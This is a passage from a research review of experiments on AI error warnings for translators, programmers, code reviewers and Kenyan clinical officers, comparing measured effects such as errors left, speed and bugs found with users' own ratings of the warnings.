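An edit prompted by a highlight can still be a good one, because the translators without highlights may have missed a real error. To see whether the extra edits helped, the assessors marked the remaining errors in a random sample of 148 sentences. They also scored whole sentences from 0 to 100. These scores did not differ much between the groups, but the error counts differed much more.

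| | No highlights | Model uncertainty | xCOMET | Near-ideal highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text edited, Italian | 5% | 13% | 16% | 12% |
| Errors left, Italian | 98 | 119 | 99 | 44 |
| Text edited, Dutch | 14% | 11% | 9% | 10% |
| Errors left, Dutch | 101 | 84 | 134 | 120 |
| Planted errors corrected, both languages | 44% | 60% | 60% | 63% |

The error counts are averages per translator. Before correction, the same sentences contained 150 errors in Italian and 134 in Dutch.

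In Italian, translators edited much more with all three kinds of highlights than without any, but they left fewer errors only with the near-ideal ones. Those given xCOMET's highlights changed three times as much text as those without highlights and left almost exactly as many errors. Many of their extra edits were probably matters of taste, or replaced one error with another. These results are consistent with the accuracy of highlights mattering a great deal.

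In Dutch, by contrast, translators with near-ideal highlights left more errors than those without highlights, and those with model-uncertainty highlights left the fewest. The group with xCOMET's highlights left as many errors as the machine translation had contained. Most of the extra errors in this group, compared with the group without highlights, were readability problems (47 against 21). There is no obvious reason why accurate highlights would help in one language and hurt in the other. Each group had three translators, so one careful or careless person could change the average considerably, and differences between people may explain much of both patterns.

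### The planted errors

Translators corrected 44% of the planted errors without highlights and between 60% and 63% with them. The researchers put the gain at 16 to 20 percentage points. They do not report a significance test, and only six people worked in each condition across the two languages. But translators in Leiden also fixed more planted errors with highlights, which makes a real benefit more likely.

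The near-ideal highlights marked 11 of the 13 planted errors in Dutch but only 5 in Italian, apparently because at least two of the three earlier Italian editors had not corrected the others. The highlights based on model uncertainty marked all 13 in both languages, but translators who used them corrected no more of the errors than those who used xCOMET highlights, which missed over a third.

Marking a critical error was often not enough to get it corrected. In one abstract, the English stated that there were no significant differences, and the researchers removed the "no" from the translation. Highlights based on model uncertainty flagged the sentence in both languages, but only two of the six translators who saw the highlight corrected the error, compared with three of the six who worked without highlights. Translators who have already rejected many false highlights may not look closely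 at a correct one.

Some translators may also have relied on the highlights too much. One planted error was an added piece of text with no basis in the English. All six translators without highlights removed it. xCOMET did not flag it in either language, and only three of the six translators who saw xCOMET's highlights removed it. This looks like automation bias, although six people and one error are too few to be sure.

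In another case, the translators with near-ideal highlights often corrected a wrong acronym that was not highlighted, while nobody without highlights did. A second wrong acronym in the same sentence was highlighted in Dutch, which may have led some of them to check both. The groups may also have differed in how carefully they checked acronyms, in which case the highlights did not cause all of the overall gain.

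### What the translators thought

Most of the 18 translators with highlights did not believe they had benefited. Only three agreed that the highlights had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and 14 disagreed. One agreed that the highlights had influenced their editing, and 12 disagreed. Six of those 12 were translating into Italian, where translators with highlights edited more than twice as much as those without.

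The belief that the highlights caught nothing extra is understandable. If the gain was real, the highlights helped each translator correct about two more planted errors in a task of more than 300 sentences. As in Leiden, such a small gain was easier to overlook than the needless highlights. One translator called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Others stopped relying on them after noticing errors the highlights had missed.

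Translators made these criticisms of the near-ideal highlights too. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the near-ideal and xCOMET highlights an average of 2.0 for usefulness, and the model-uncertainty highlights 2.7. For accuracy, the near-ideal and model-uncertainty highlights both received 2.8, and xCOMET's received 2.3. One translator strongly agreed that the near-ideal highlights had made the work faster, but three of the other five strongly disagreed.

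A near-ideal highlight can still be unhelpful because it shows only where earlier editors made changes, so translators have to work out for themselves what the problem is and how far it extends. Imminent's *Can Word-level Quality Estimation Inform and Improve Machine Translation Post-editing?*, an early account of the experiment, reports one translator's complaint about sometimes having to edit "not just the highlighted word but the entire sentence".

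### Is accuracy the bottleneck?

The researchers conclude that greater accuracy might not be the deciding factor in making highlights useful to professionals. Their results count against the belief that better highlights will automatically make translators faster and happier. If near-ideal highlights had saved nearly everyone half their time, even this small experiment would probably have shown it clearly.

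A smaller benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. If translators' speeds had a standard deviation of 30% of the average, a simple comparison of two groups of six would give a 95% confidence interval extending almost 40 percentage points either side of the estimated difference in speed. Balancing the groups by speed makes the comparison more precise, but the experiment still could not rule out a time saving that a translation agency would pay for.

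The similar ratings are also weak evidence that translators cannot tell good highlights from bad. Each person rated only the kind they had used in the main task, so a strict rater in one group and a lenient one in another could hide a difference of a full point. In Leiden, each translator used two kinds of highlights, and they rated one as significantly more accurate even though it agreed less well with human edits. Translators may therefore notice differences between highlights without preferring the ones that score best.

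It is also unclear how accurate highlights for translators can become. The near-ideal highlights had an F1 of 0.28 to 0.46 against the edits of the translators who saw them, depending on the language and subject. Shenoy and colleagues counted words instead of characters, so their F1 threshold of 0.80 isn't directly comparable. But even experienced annotators in the study by Almaghout and colleagues reached an F1 of only 0.51 against one another. An F1 of 0.80 may be possible when the highlights are based on and scored against the same person's judgment of what is wrong, but may be out of reach when they have to suit a different translator.

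The Italian error counts are the best evidence that the accuracy of highlights may matter, since extra editing led to fewer errors only with the near-ideal highlights. A larger experiment could test whether that result holds by having each translator work with near-ideal highlights, automatic ones and none. It would also need to count the remaining errors, because neither the translators' opinions nor the scores for whole sentences showed the difference.

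## Programmers shown which code is uncertain

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to correct faulty AI-written code. Highlights on words that the AI model had given a low probability did not help, and the programmers rated them poorly. When the highlights marked words that other programmers had changed, participants worked faster and gave better ratings than with the first kind. Their opinions mostly matched the measured effects, unlike in both translation experiments, where opinions were a poor guide to what the highlights did.

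The code came from Codex, a 2022 OpenAI model that newer models have long since replaced. The experiment is still useful for understanding highlights, but it provides little evidence about the quality of AI-written code today.

### How the experiment worked

All the participants worked for one large US technology company and knew Python, a common programming language. Half had used Python for more than five years, but 16 had never used an AI tool that completes code. Each participant had up to ten minutes for each of three short exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They started from Codex's faulty solution and could run tests at any time to check their corrections.

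Everyone received the same solution to a given exercise. Only the highlighting varied, and each programmer did one exercise in each of three conditions:

- **No highlights.**
- **Improbability highlights.** These marked words and symbols to which Codex had given a probability below about 69%.
- **Edit-based highlights.** These marked words and symbols that at least four out of six other programmers had changed when correcting the same solution.

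The researchers chose the thresholds so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text across the three exercises, 205 and 203 characters. However, most of the edit-based highlights were in one exercise. In the other two, programmers with improbability highlights saw highlights that were both more numerous and worse.

### Why an improbable word is not a wrong word

A language model writes code one small piece at a time and gives every possible next piece a probability. If there are many reasonable ways to continue, each gets a low probability. For example, if a variable could be named "result", "output" or "answer", the model might give each name a probability of about a third. Its choice would then fall below the threshold and be highlighted, although nothing is wrong with it. But a mistake that is common in the model's training data might have a probability of 95% and not be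 highlighted.

The Base 7 exercise shows the difference. The program had to convert numbers to base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6, so that 100 becomes 202. Codex's solution added an unwanted 0 to every answer. The improbability highlights marked correct keywords such as "class", "if", "else" and "return". These words begin a new step, where the code could often continue in several ways. The only edit-based highlight was on the faulty "0", and deleting that 0 was enough to pass all the tests.

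The programmers left 35% of the words with edit-based highlights unchanged, compared with 54% of the same words without highlights. Improbability highlights made less difference: the programmers left 74% of those words unchanged with highlights and 77% without. They mostly ignored marks that made no sense to them, whereas the translators into Italian edited far more with any kind of highlight.

Probability remained a poor guide to errors in later models. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) collected programs written by GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder. They used stronger models to look for the smallest change that would make each failing program pass its tests, then checked whether the original models had given the changed lines lower probabilities. A randomly chosen correct line had a higher probability than a randomly chosen faulty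 one 61% of the time for GPT-4o and 55% for Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Speed, test results and ratings

| | No highlights | Improbability highlights | Edit-based highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per exercise (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Workload (0–100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

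The only clearly significant difference in time was between the two kinds of highlight (p = 0.003). Edit-based highlights saved about 40 seconds compared with no highlights, but this result was borderline (p = 0.066). The evidence that well-placed highlights are better than badly placed ones is therefore good, while the evidence that they are better than none is weaker. Programmers also added significantly fewer characters with edit-based highlights than with none, which suggests that their corrections were more targeted. The differences in tests passed (p = 0.145) and workload (p = 0.228) were not significant, but a sample of 30 people is too small to rule out a worthwhile improvement in either.

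The usefulness score combines three questions: whether the highlights helped the programmer decide what to edit, whether they were distracting, and whether the programmer would pay for them. The edit-based highlights, which also did better on the timings, scored significantly higher, but their average was still just below the neutral midpoint of 4. Some programmers complained that a highlight showed them where to look but not what to do. One did not know whether to delete the marked word, add something to it or rewrite the whole line.

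Programmers' opinions may have been more accurate than translators' because programmers could run the tests. If they changed a highlighted word and the program then worked, they knew the highlight had marked a real error. Translators rarely get such quick and definite feedback. The experiment did not test this explanation.

### The time limit and the made-to-measure highlights

The ten-minute limit probably made the differences in speed look smaller than they were. Programmers ran out of time in 70% of exercises without highlights, 70% with improbability highlights and 44% with edit-based highlights. The researchers recorded each unfinished exercise as taking ten minutes, however much longer it would have taken.

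The time limit also affected the other measures. In two of the three exercises, everyone who finished in time passed all the tests, so the share of tests passed largely measures who finished. Programmers who ran out of time reported a higher average workload (53) than those who finished (36). Speed, test results and workload therefore provide less independent evidence than three measures normally would.

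A bigger limitation is that the edit-based highlights came from people who had already corrected the same three solutions. This method can't produce highlights for new work, and the near-ideal highlights in *QE4PE* have the same limitation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general predictor on records of how programmers edit AI-written code. Such a predictor would tend to miss the mistakes that programmers themselves overlook, which are the ones they most need warnings about. Gros and Devanbu instead trained small classifiers to find faulty lines from a language model's internal representation of the code. In the same comparison of a correct and a faulty line, these classifiers were right 76% to 83% of the time. But their accuracy fell to between 57% and 66% when they were trained only on other kinds of exercise and then tested on code for real software projects.

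Even perfect highlights on existing code cannot mark missing code. In Base 7, deleting the "0" left a program that passed the tests but failed in a special case they did not cover. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted a program with this fault, as did three of the ten with improbability highlights and two of the eleven with none. The fault was about equally common in each group, but programmers with edit-based highlights submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for those with improbability highlights and 7.5 for those with none. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from stopping too early. Several participants showed signs of automation bias, saying they had taken the absence of highlights to mean that the code was correct.

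### When satisfaction with the tool hides the value of the warning

At the end, the programmers ranked the three tools by satisfaction. Thirteen put the tool with edit-based highlights first, nine the one without highlights, and eight the one with improbability highlights. No two tools differed significantly in these rankings, even though the programmers had found one kind of highlight clearly more useful than the other.

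The rankings seem to have depended more on the code than on the highlights. Each programmer used each tool on a randomly assigned exercise, and some of Codex's solutions were much better than others. For one exercise, Codex wrote code in the style of Ruby, a different programming language. One participant put the tool with edit-based highlights "dead last by a long shot" and preferred the one with improbability highlights because its code worked. In four cases, programmers rated the edit-based highlights as more useful but ranked the tool with improbability highlights higher, while two did the reverse.

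A general satisfaction score can hide an improvement in the highlights. Suppose that satisfaction depends 80% on the code and 20% on the highlights. If a developer improves the highlights by one point on a seven-point scale, overall satisfaction rises by only 0.2 points. A small difference in the quality of the code could easily mask that change.

A general rating may also fail to reflect a large benefit. In an experiment from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), 120 people compared cars using a search tool based on GPT-3, another old model. For one difficult comparison, the tool often gave a wrong measurement. Only 26% of people chose the right car without highlights, compared with 53% when the tool marked improbable numbers in red and 58% when it also marked probable ones in green. Yet people rated the overall search experience 4.2 out of 5 without highlights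 and 3.9 and 3.7 with them, differences that were not significant. The red numbers prompted many people to search again, which took extra time. Most people without highlights did not realize that the answer was wrong.

Low probability was a better sign of error here than in the programming exercises, probably because a car has only one correct cargo volume. If a model gives several numbers a substantial probability, most of them must be wrong, whereas several names for a variable can all be right. The researchers had also set up the difficult comparison so that the wrong numbers would tend to be improbable.

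### Experiments with newer models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 used newer models, though none is still among the best. Users' ratings matched the measured effects in one experiment, partly matched them in another and differed from them in a third.

User ratings and measured effects agreed in the largest study, where neither showed a benefit. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw improbable words shaded in red, and another quarter saw no sign of uncertainty. The shading did not significantly change accuracy (65% with it and 66% without), time taken or ratings of the system. In their comments, some people said the shading guided their attention, and others called it "visual noise".

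The shading made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% without it. Half of the AI's answers were wrong and accuracy did not rise, so people must have accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Marking a few doubtful words may have made the rest of the answer seem more reliable.

User ratings and measured results partly matched in an experiment on highlights that came with explanations. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to check long answers from a small model, Qwen3-8B, before passing them to a colleague. Each person could check five statements per answer. One of the two tools tested labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, highlighted specific claims, listed the most doubtful first, explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check it.

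People rated the support from U-Lens at 5.69 out of 7 and the labels at 3.08. They also worked faster with U-Lens (22 minutes against 29) and wasted fewer of their five checks on statements without errors (0.13 on average against 1.75). But they were not significantly more accurate in their final judgments of whether the statements were correct (72.5% against 62.5%), although with 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of that size. The high ratings fairly reflected easier and better-directed work, but they are not evidence of better judgment. The experiment also had no group without warnings, and at least one person admitted to reading the unmarked text less carefully.

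In the third experiment, the tool improved the work but the ratings did not show it. In *HiLDe*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) designed a programming assistant to avoid the problem with improbability highlights. A second AI model estimates how much each alternative would change the program, and the assistant highlights the places where the choice matters. Programmers can then see the alternatives with short explanations. For example, the assistant may highlight a weak method of protecting passwords and offer a stronger one, but it usually won't highlight a variable name.

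Eighteen programmers did two security-related tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model. Their programs averaged 2.67 security flaws with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, a significant 31% reduction. Tasks took about two minutes longer with HiLDe, a borderline result (p = 0.053). Yet the programmers rated HiLDe's alternatives no more helpful than the ordinary assistant's (3.9 against 4.0 out of 5), and reported similar control, workload and confidence in their solutions with both assistants. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the highlights from that of the explained alternatives.

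The programmers could run tests here too, but the tests checked only whether the program did its basic job. Most participants knew little about security, so they could not easily notice a flaw they had left in or avoided. Confidence is a weak guide in such cases. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written statements about what a piece of code does. These programmers judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. One participant in the HiLDe experiment had been very confident about the programs written with the ordinary assistant, but wanted to lower the earlier score after HiLDe's alternatives drew attention to possible security problems.

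## Code reviewers who start from an AI review

Programmers also rely on colleagues to find flaws they have missed. In most software teams, a programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a pull request. One or more reviewers read the new code and comment on lines that worry them. The programmer then revises the code or explains why it should stay as it is, and the team merges the change into the program once the reviewers are satisfied. Reviewers look for bugs and for code that works now but will be hard to maintain. AI tools now write review comments too. Each is an error warning with an explanation, and many include a correction suggestion.

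Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave developers an AI review as a starting point. The developers kept most of its comments, but they found no more of the planted issues than those who started without one, and they saved no time. The AI was GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed, so the experiment is outdated as a test of the software but still useful as evidence of how people react to a ready-made list of problems.

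### How the experiment worked

The 29 participants had been programming for 11 years on average, and all but one worked as professional developers. The code for review came from six small programs, such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe, each with a Java and a Python version. The researchers planted 48 issues across the twelve versions. About 70% of these made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it. The rest were functional faults, though the researchers avoided obvious ones that would crash a program.

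Each participant reviewed up to three programs, each in a different condition:

- **No AI review.** The reviewer started from nothing.
- **GPT-4 review.** The reviewer started from GPT-4's comments on the program. The researchers had simply asked it for a detailed code review.
- **Complete review.** The reviewer started from comments on exactly the planted issues. The researchers wrote these comments, had ChatGPT reword them and told participants that software had generated them. This was a perfect-warning condition, like the near-ideal highlights in translation.

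Reviewers could delete or reword the comments they received and add their own. They then rated their confidence in the finished review from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 72 reviews, with 24 reviews and the same mix of programs in each of the three conditions.

### More comments, but no more planted issues

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues listed (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
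| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence (mean, 1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 8.8 issues on average, and the reviewers kept 7.1 of them. The researchers report that the average share kept was 89%. Since 7.1 is only 81% of 8.8, they probably calculated the share for each review and averaged the results. Reviewers evidently thought most of the issues were valid.

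Reviews written with GPT-4's help listed about 50% more issues than those written without it, but the median share of planted issues found was 50% in both conditions. The extra comments were mostly about less important matters. Two developers who had not taken part rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. Their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted issues, 1.8 for other issues found by unaided reviewers, and 1.6 for other issues raised by GPT-4. For example, GPT-4 commented that the logic of some code was sound but might benefit from an explanation. It also missed a serious bug in a program that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

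The 89% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much GPT-4 helped. Reviewers have little reason to delete a true but trivial comment, since keeping it takes no effort, but the author of the code then has more to read. Reviews that started from GPT-4's comments averaged 28 sentences, compared with 16 for those written from scratch, and covered no more lines of code.

### What the reviewers could have found

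GPT-4's reviews already named 42% of the planted issues on average, which left 58 of every 100 for the reviewer to find. Unaided reviewers found half of all planted issues. If reviewers with GPT-4's comments had kept its 42 and found half of the other 58, they would have reached about 71%. They reached 50%, which means they found only about 8 of the 58.

This calculation mixes a mean (42%) with medians (50%), so it is only a rough estimate. It also assumes that the issues GPT-4 missed were no harder for people to find than the ones it caught. If GPT-4 had caught only issues that the reviewers would have found anyway, the expected total would be 50%, the same share they found. In that case, the AI review would have added nothing, but it would not have made the reviewers less careful.

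The places where reviewers commented suggest that the AI review did narrow their attention. Without AI, the 24 reviews covered 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 371 with GPT-4's comments and 407 with the complete review. Individual reviews were about equally wide-ranging in all three conditions, so the totals differed because reviewers who started from the same comments concentrated on the same places. For one program, three reviewers without AI raised eight issues in places where only one of them had commented, compared with three such issues from three reviewers who had GPT-4's comments.

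This automation bias may matter more for a team than for one person, because a second reviewer is most useful for noticing what the first one missed. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers finish their own review before they look at the AI's comments. This would protect their independent judgment but would probably not save time.

The experiment was too small to show that GPT-4 made no difference. The estimated odds of finding a planted issue were almost exactly the same with and without GPT-4's comments, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to twice the odds. If unaided reviewers find an issue half the time, that interval corresponds to reviewers with GPT-4's comments finding it about 33% to 66% of the time. The hoped-for 71% is just outside this range, but the real uncertainty is probably greater because the statistical model treats issues in the same review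 as independent.

### Time and confidence

Reviewers took longer on average when they started from either kind of AI review, but the differences were not significant. The researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings because of obvious recording errors. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI reviews slow people down, and they show no sign of a time saving.

Even a correct comment takes time to read and check against the code. Reviewers who received the complete review also could not know it was complete, so they kept looking and added more than five issues of their own on average. They could have saved time by stopping at the end of the list, but doing the same with GPT-4's list would have missed more than half of the planted issues.

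Confidence hardly changed either. Reviewers given the complete review usually submitted all of the planted issues, twice the share that unaided reviewers found, but rated their confidence only 0.3 points higher, which was not a significant difference. The higher share was expected because the review listed every planted issue, but the reviewers did not know that. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on understanding the program, which a list of its problems does little to improve.

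### A company that adopted an AI reviewer

The same contrast between accepted comments and measured time appears in ordinary work. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied Beko, a home appliance maker whose software teams used an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. The study analysed 4,335 pull requests from three projects, including 1,568 from after the teams adopted the tool.

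For part of this period, Beko required pull request authors to label every comment before closing the request. Authors labelled 73.8% of the AI's comments "resolved", which was supposed to mean they had made the suggested change. The share ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another.

Developers also spoke well of the tool. Of the 22 who answered a general survey, 14 saw a minor improvement in the quality of the code. Ten thought the tool had sped up development, while three thought it had slowed it down. One praised it as "very effective in detecting overlooked code smells", meaning signs of poor design. Others complained about suggestions unrelated to the task.

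Over the same period, the average time to close a pull request rose 42%, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The AI's comments did not clearly replace human ones. Reviewers averaged 0.31 comments per pull request before the tool arrived and 0.28 afterwards, which was not a significant change.

The labels may be unreliable. The 73.8% corresponds to more than 1,000 comments, but the researchers counted only 88 commits (saved sets of changes) between the AI's comments and the first human comment, and another 69 after that. One commit can deal with several comments, so the labels could still be right. But authors had to choose a label to close the request, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have clicked "resolved" without changing anything.

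### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

The longer closing times don't prove that the AI reviewer slowed the company down, because other things may have changed when the tool arrived. Much of the data came from the summer, when many developers were on holiday and requests might have waited longer for review. The code changes may also have become larger or more difficult.

The mix of projects can also affect the average. One of Beko's three projects took over 20 hours to close a typical request even before the AI reviewer was introduced, while the other two took about 3 and 6 hours. Suppose a slow project takes 20 hours per request and a fast one takes 4. If the slow project's share of requests rises from 10% to 20%, the average rises from 5.6 to 7.2 hours, even though neither project has slowed down.

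At Beko, closing times rose by more than half in two projects and fell by about half in the third, from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes. All three changes were statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but either the tool or something else that happened at the same time could have caused them.

Closing time can also include hours when nobody is working on the request, such as overnight, and a longer wait may be worthwhile if the author is fixing real bugs. Beko could have measured the tool's effect by randomly choosing which pull requests received an AI review, then recording the hours people spent on each pull request and the bugs that turned up later.

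Randomised experiments on related tools have found both longer and shorter reviews. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial in which software turned reviewers' comments into proposed code changes. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these proposals, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when the software showed the proposals to the code's author but hid them from reviewers unless they chose to look. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant shortened the average review by 23%. The effect on review time may therefore depend on who has to read the AI's output and when.

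### How often AI comments lead to changes

Estimates of how often developers act on AI comments vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 AI comments in open-source projects. Developers had marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of OpenAI Codex's. These figures are similar to Beko's.

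Studies that look for changes in the code find much lower rates. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, reports that developers adopted 16.6% of the AI's code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) used language models to judge which comments later changes had dealt with, and found that they had dealt with between 0.9% and 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of human ones. Nobody changed the file commented on before merging the request after about 80% of AI comments, compared with 8% of human comments.

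Some of the gap between 73% and 17% must come from differences between tools and projects. Most of the tools that Sun and colleagues studied were simple and used older models. But the two figures also measure different things. On GitHub, the website that hosts these projects, "resolved" means only that someone has clicked a button to close a discussion. A developer may do so after fixing a bug, or to clear away a comment that is wrong.

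An AI comment that nobody marked as resolved may still have been useful. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to such a comment. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the advice, often with a brief "Fixed" or "Done". In another 112, the developer explained that the code was that way on purpose, and in 67 the developer said the AI was wrong.

Developers also accept comments more often when they are easy to act on. They acted on 75.5% of comments that included replacement code they could apply directly, and 64.6% of those that did not. The translators in Leiden similarly preferred highlights with suggested wording. A company could probably raise its tool's acceptance rate by having it comment on spelling and naming and attach a fix to each comment, even if the tool found fewer serious bugs.

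Accepted changes also don't always improve the program. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, the AI suggestions developers adopted were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the human suggestions were. Some of the added code may have been necessary, for example to handle unusual input, but more complex code is generally harder to maintain.

### What developers say in 2026

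Developers now view AI review very favourably. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company in July and August 2026. Among those asked how AI had affected their reviews, 78% said it had improved quality and 4% said it had reduced it. On speed, 68% said it had helped and 11% said it had made them slower.

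Despite these opinions, developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who did not. The most likely reason is that overworked reviewers are more inclined to use AI, and AI-written code has given them more to review. AI might save time on each review without making the total workload manageable. The survey cannot settle this because it did not measure how long reviews took or what bugs reviewers found.

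Many of the same developers had reservations. About 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI. These worries are consistent with the narrowing of attention in the GPT-4 experiment, but they don't show that the developers' reviews were in fact insufficient.

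Another comparison seems to contradict users' good opinions. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Qodo, a company that sells AI review tools, in which 81% of users reported better quality. The paper then examines pull requests written by AI agents. Teams merged 45.2% of those that only AI tools had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. However, people may not bother to review a change they don't intend to use, so the lower rate may be a poor measure of the quality of the AI's comments.

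### When AI critiques help people find more bugs

An AI review can help people find more bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code written by other models. The critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. Contractors working with the critic also caught more than unaided contractors. They caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

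The task was easier than most code review. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* notes that training used fairly short answers from ChatGPT. When OpenAI later described a reviewer built to work on whole projects, it said the earlier critic was designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use.

The results are still compatible with those of Tufano and colleagues. In both experiments, people with an AI review found roughly what the AI had found. The critic was better than the contractors, so following it helped them. GPT-4's reviews included 42% of the planted issues, slightly fewer than people found alone, so reviewers who added little to them did no better. When the review listed every planted issue, reviewers submitted nearly all of them. If this pattern holds generally, the benefit of an AI review depends mainly on whether the AI is better at finding bugs than the person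 who reads it.

Current AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4 was. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each with a known bug. The agents could search the rest of the program and run code, and nobody told them there was a bug. The best, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Five months earlier, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had been 47.7%. At that pace, newer agents may well do better.

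The newer agents also seem to focus less on trivial issues. They were more likely to find severe bugs than minor ones, and were better than human reviewers at finding severe bugs, though people were better at noticing problems that would make code hard to maintain. But the test measured only recall, so it does not show how many of the agents' other comments were false alarms. The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on two very large private code collections at one company, where they more often needed knowledge of the wider project to recognise a bug.

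Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in the open-source programs. By design, the reviewers had originally caught half of these bugs. The agent found 64.2% of the other half, which adds about 32% of the total to the reviewers' 50%. This total assumes that the reviewers work independently of the agent. If they read its comments first and report only what it found, the total drops to the agent's own 71.9%.

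## A clinical warning system in Kenya

In Kenyan primary care, AI may often be better at finding mistakes than the clinicians it warns. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has about three years of medical training, treats every kind of illness and often has no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, gives its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult that checks their notes for mistakes. Every officer who answered a survey said the tool had improved the care they gave, and independent doctors found fewer errors in the records of officers who had it. But a randomised trial with nearly 10,000 patients did not show that patients did any better.

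### How AI Consult works

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the tool in detail. The officer types the patient's complaint, examination, tests, diagnosis and medicines into an electronic record. Whenever the officer finishes one of these fields and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. The model's instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines and a description of what Penda's clinics can do. Within about three seconds it returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

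- **Green** means no concerns, and a tick appears.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the officer can open the message or leave it.
- **Red** means a possible danger to the patient. A message pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

The officer can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. If the officer changes the record, the model checks it again and may return a different colour.

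OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red blood cells. The officer had diagnosed only tonsillitis. AI Consult flagged the signs of anaemia, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

An earlier version, introduced in 2024, gave advice only when officers clicked a button. After eight months, they were using it in 47% of visits (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). Some officers asked for advice only when a case seemed difficult, so they got no warning when they were confident but wrong. The newer version therefore checks every visit.

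### Alert thresholds and alert fatigue

Checking every visit risks alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because too many are unhelpful. Penda had to decide how serious a problem must be to justify an interruption, which meant trading recall against precision.

Penda set the thresholds by describing each colour in the model's instructions and adding examples. A missing vital sign, such as temperature or pulse, triggers a red alert because officers need vital signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first, the model also returned red alerts for many gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but acting on every alert would have changed the officers' work too drastically, so Penda made the rule more lenient. It also stopped alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics do not routinely take.

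The timing of the alerts caused other problems. In early tests, the model checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. In another version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a check of whatever the officer was still typing, which could produce several pop-ups in a row about unfinished notes.

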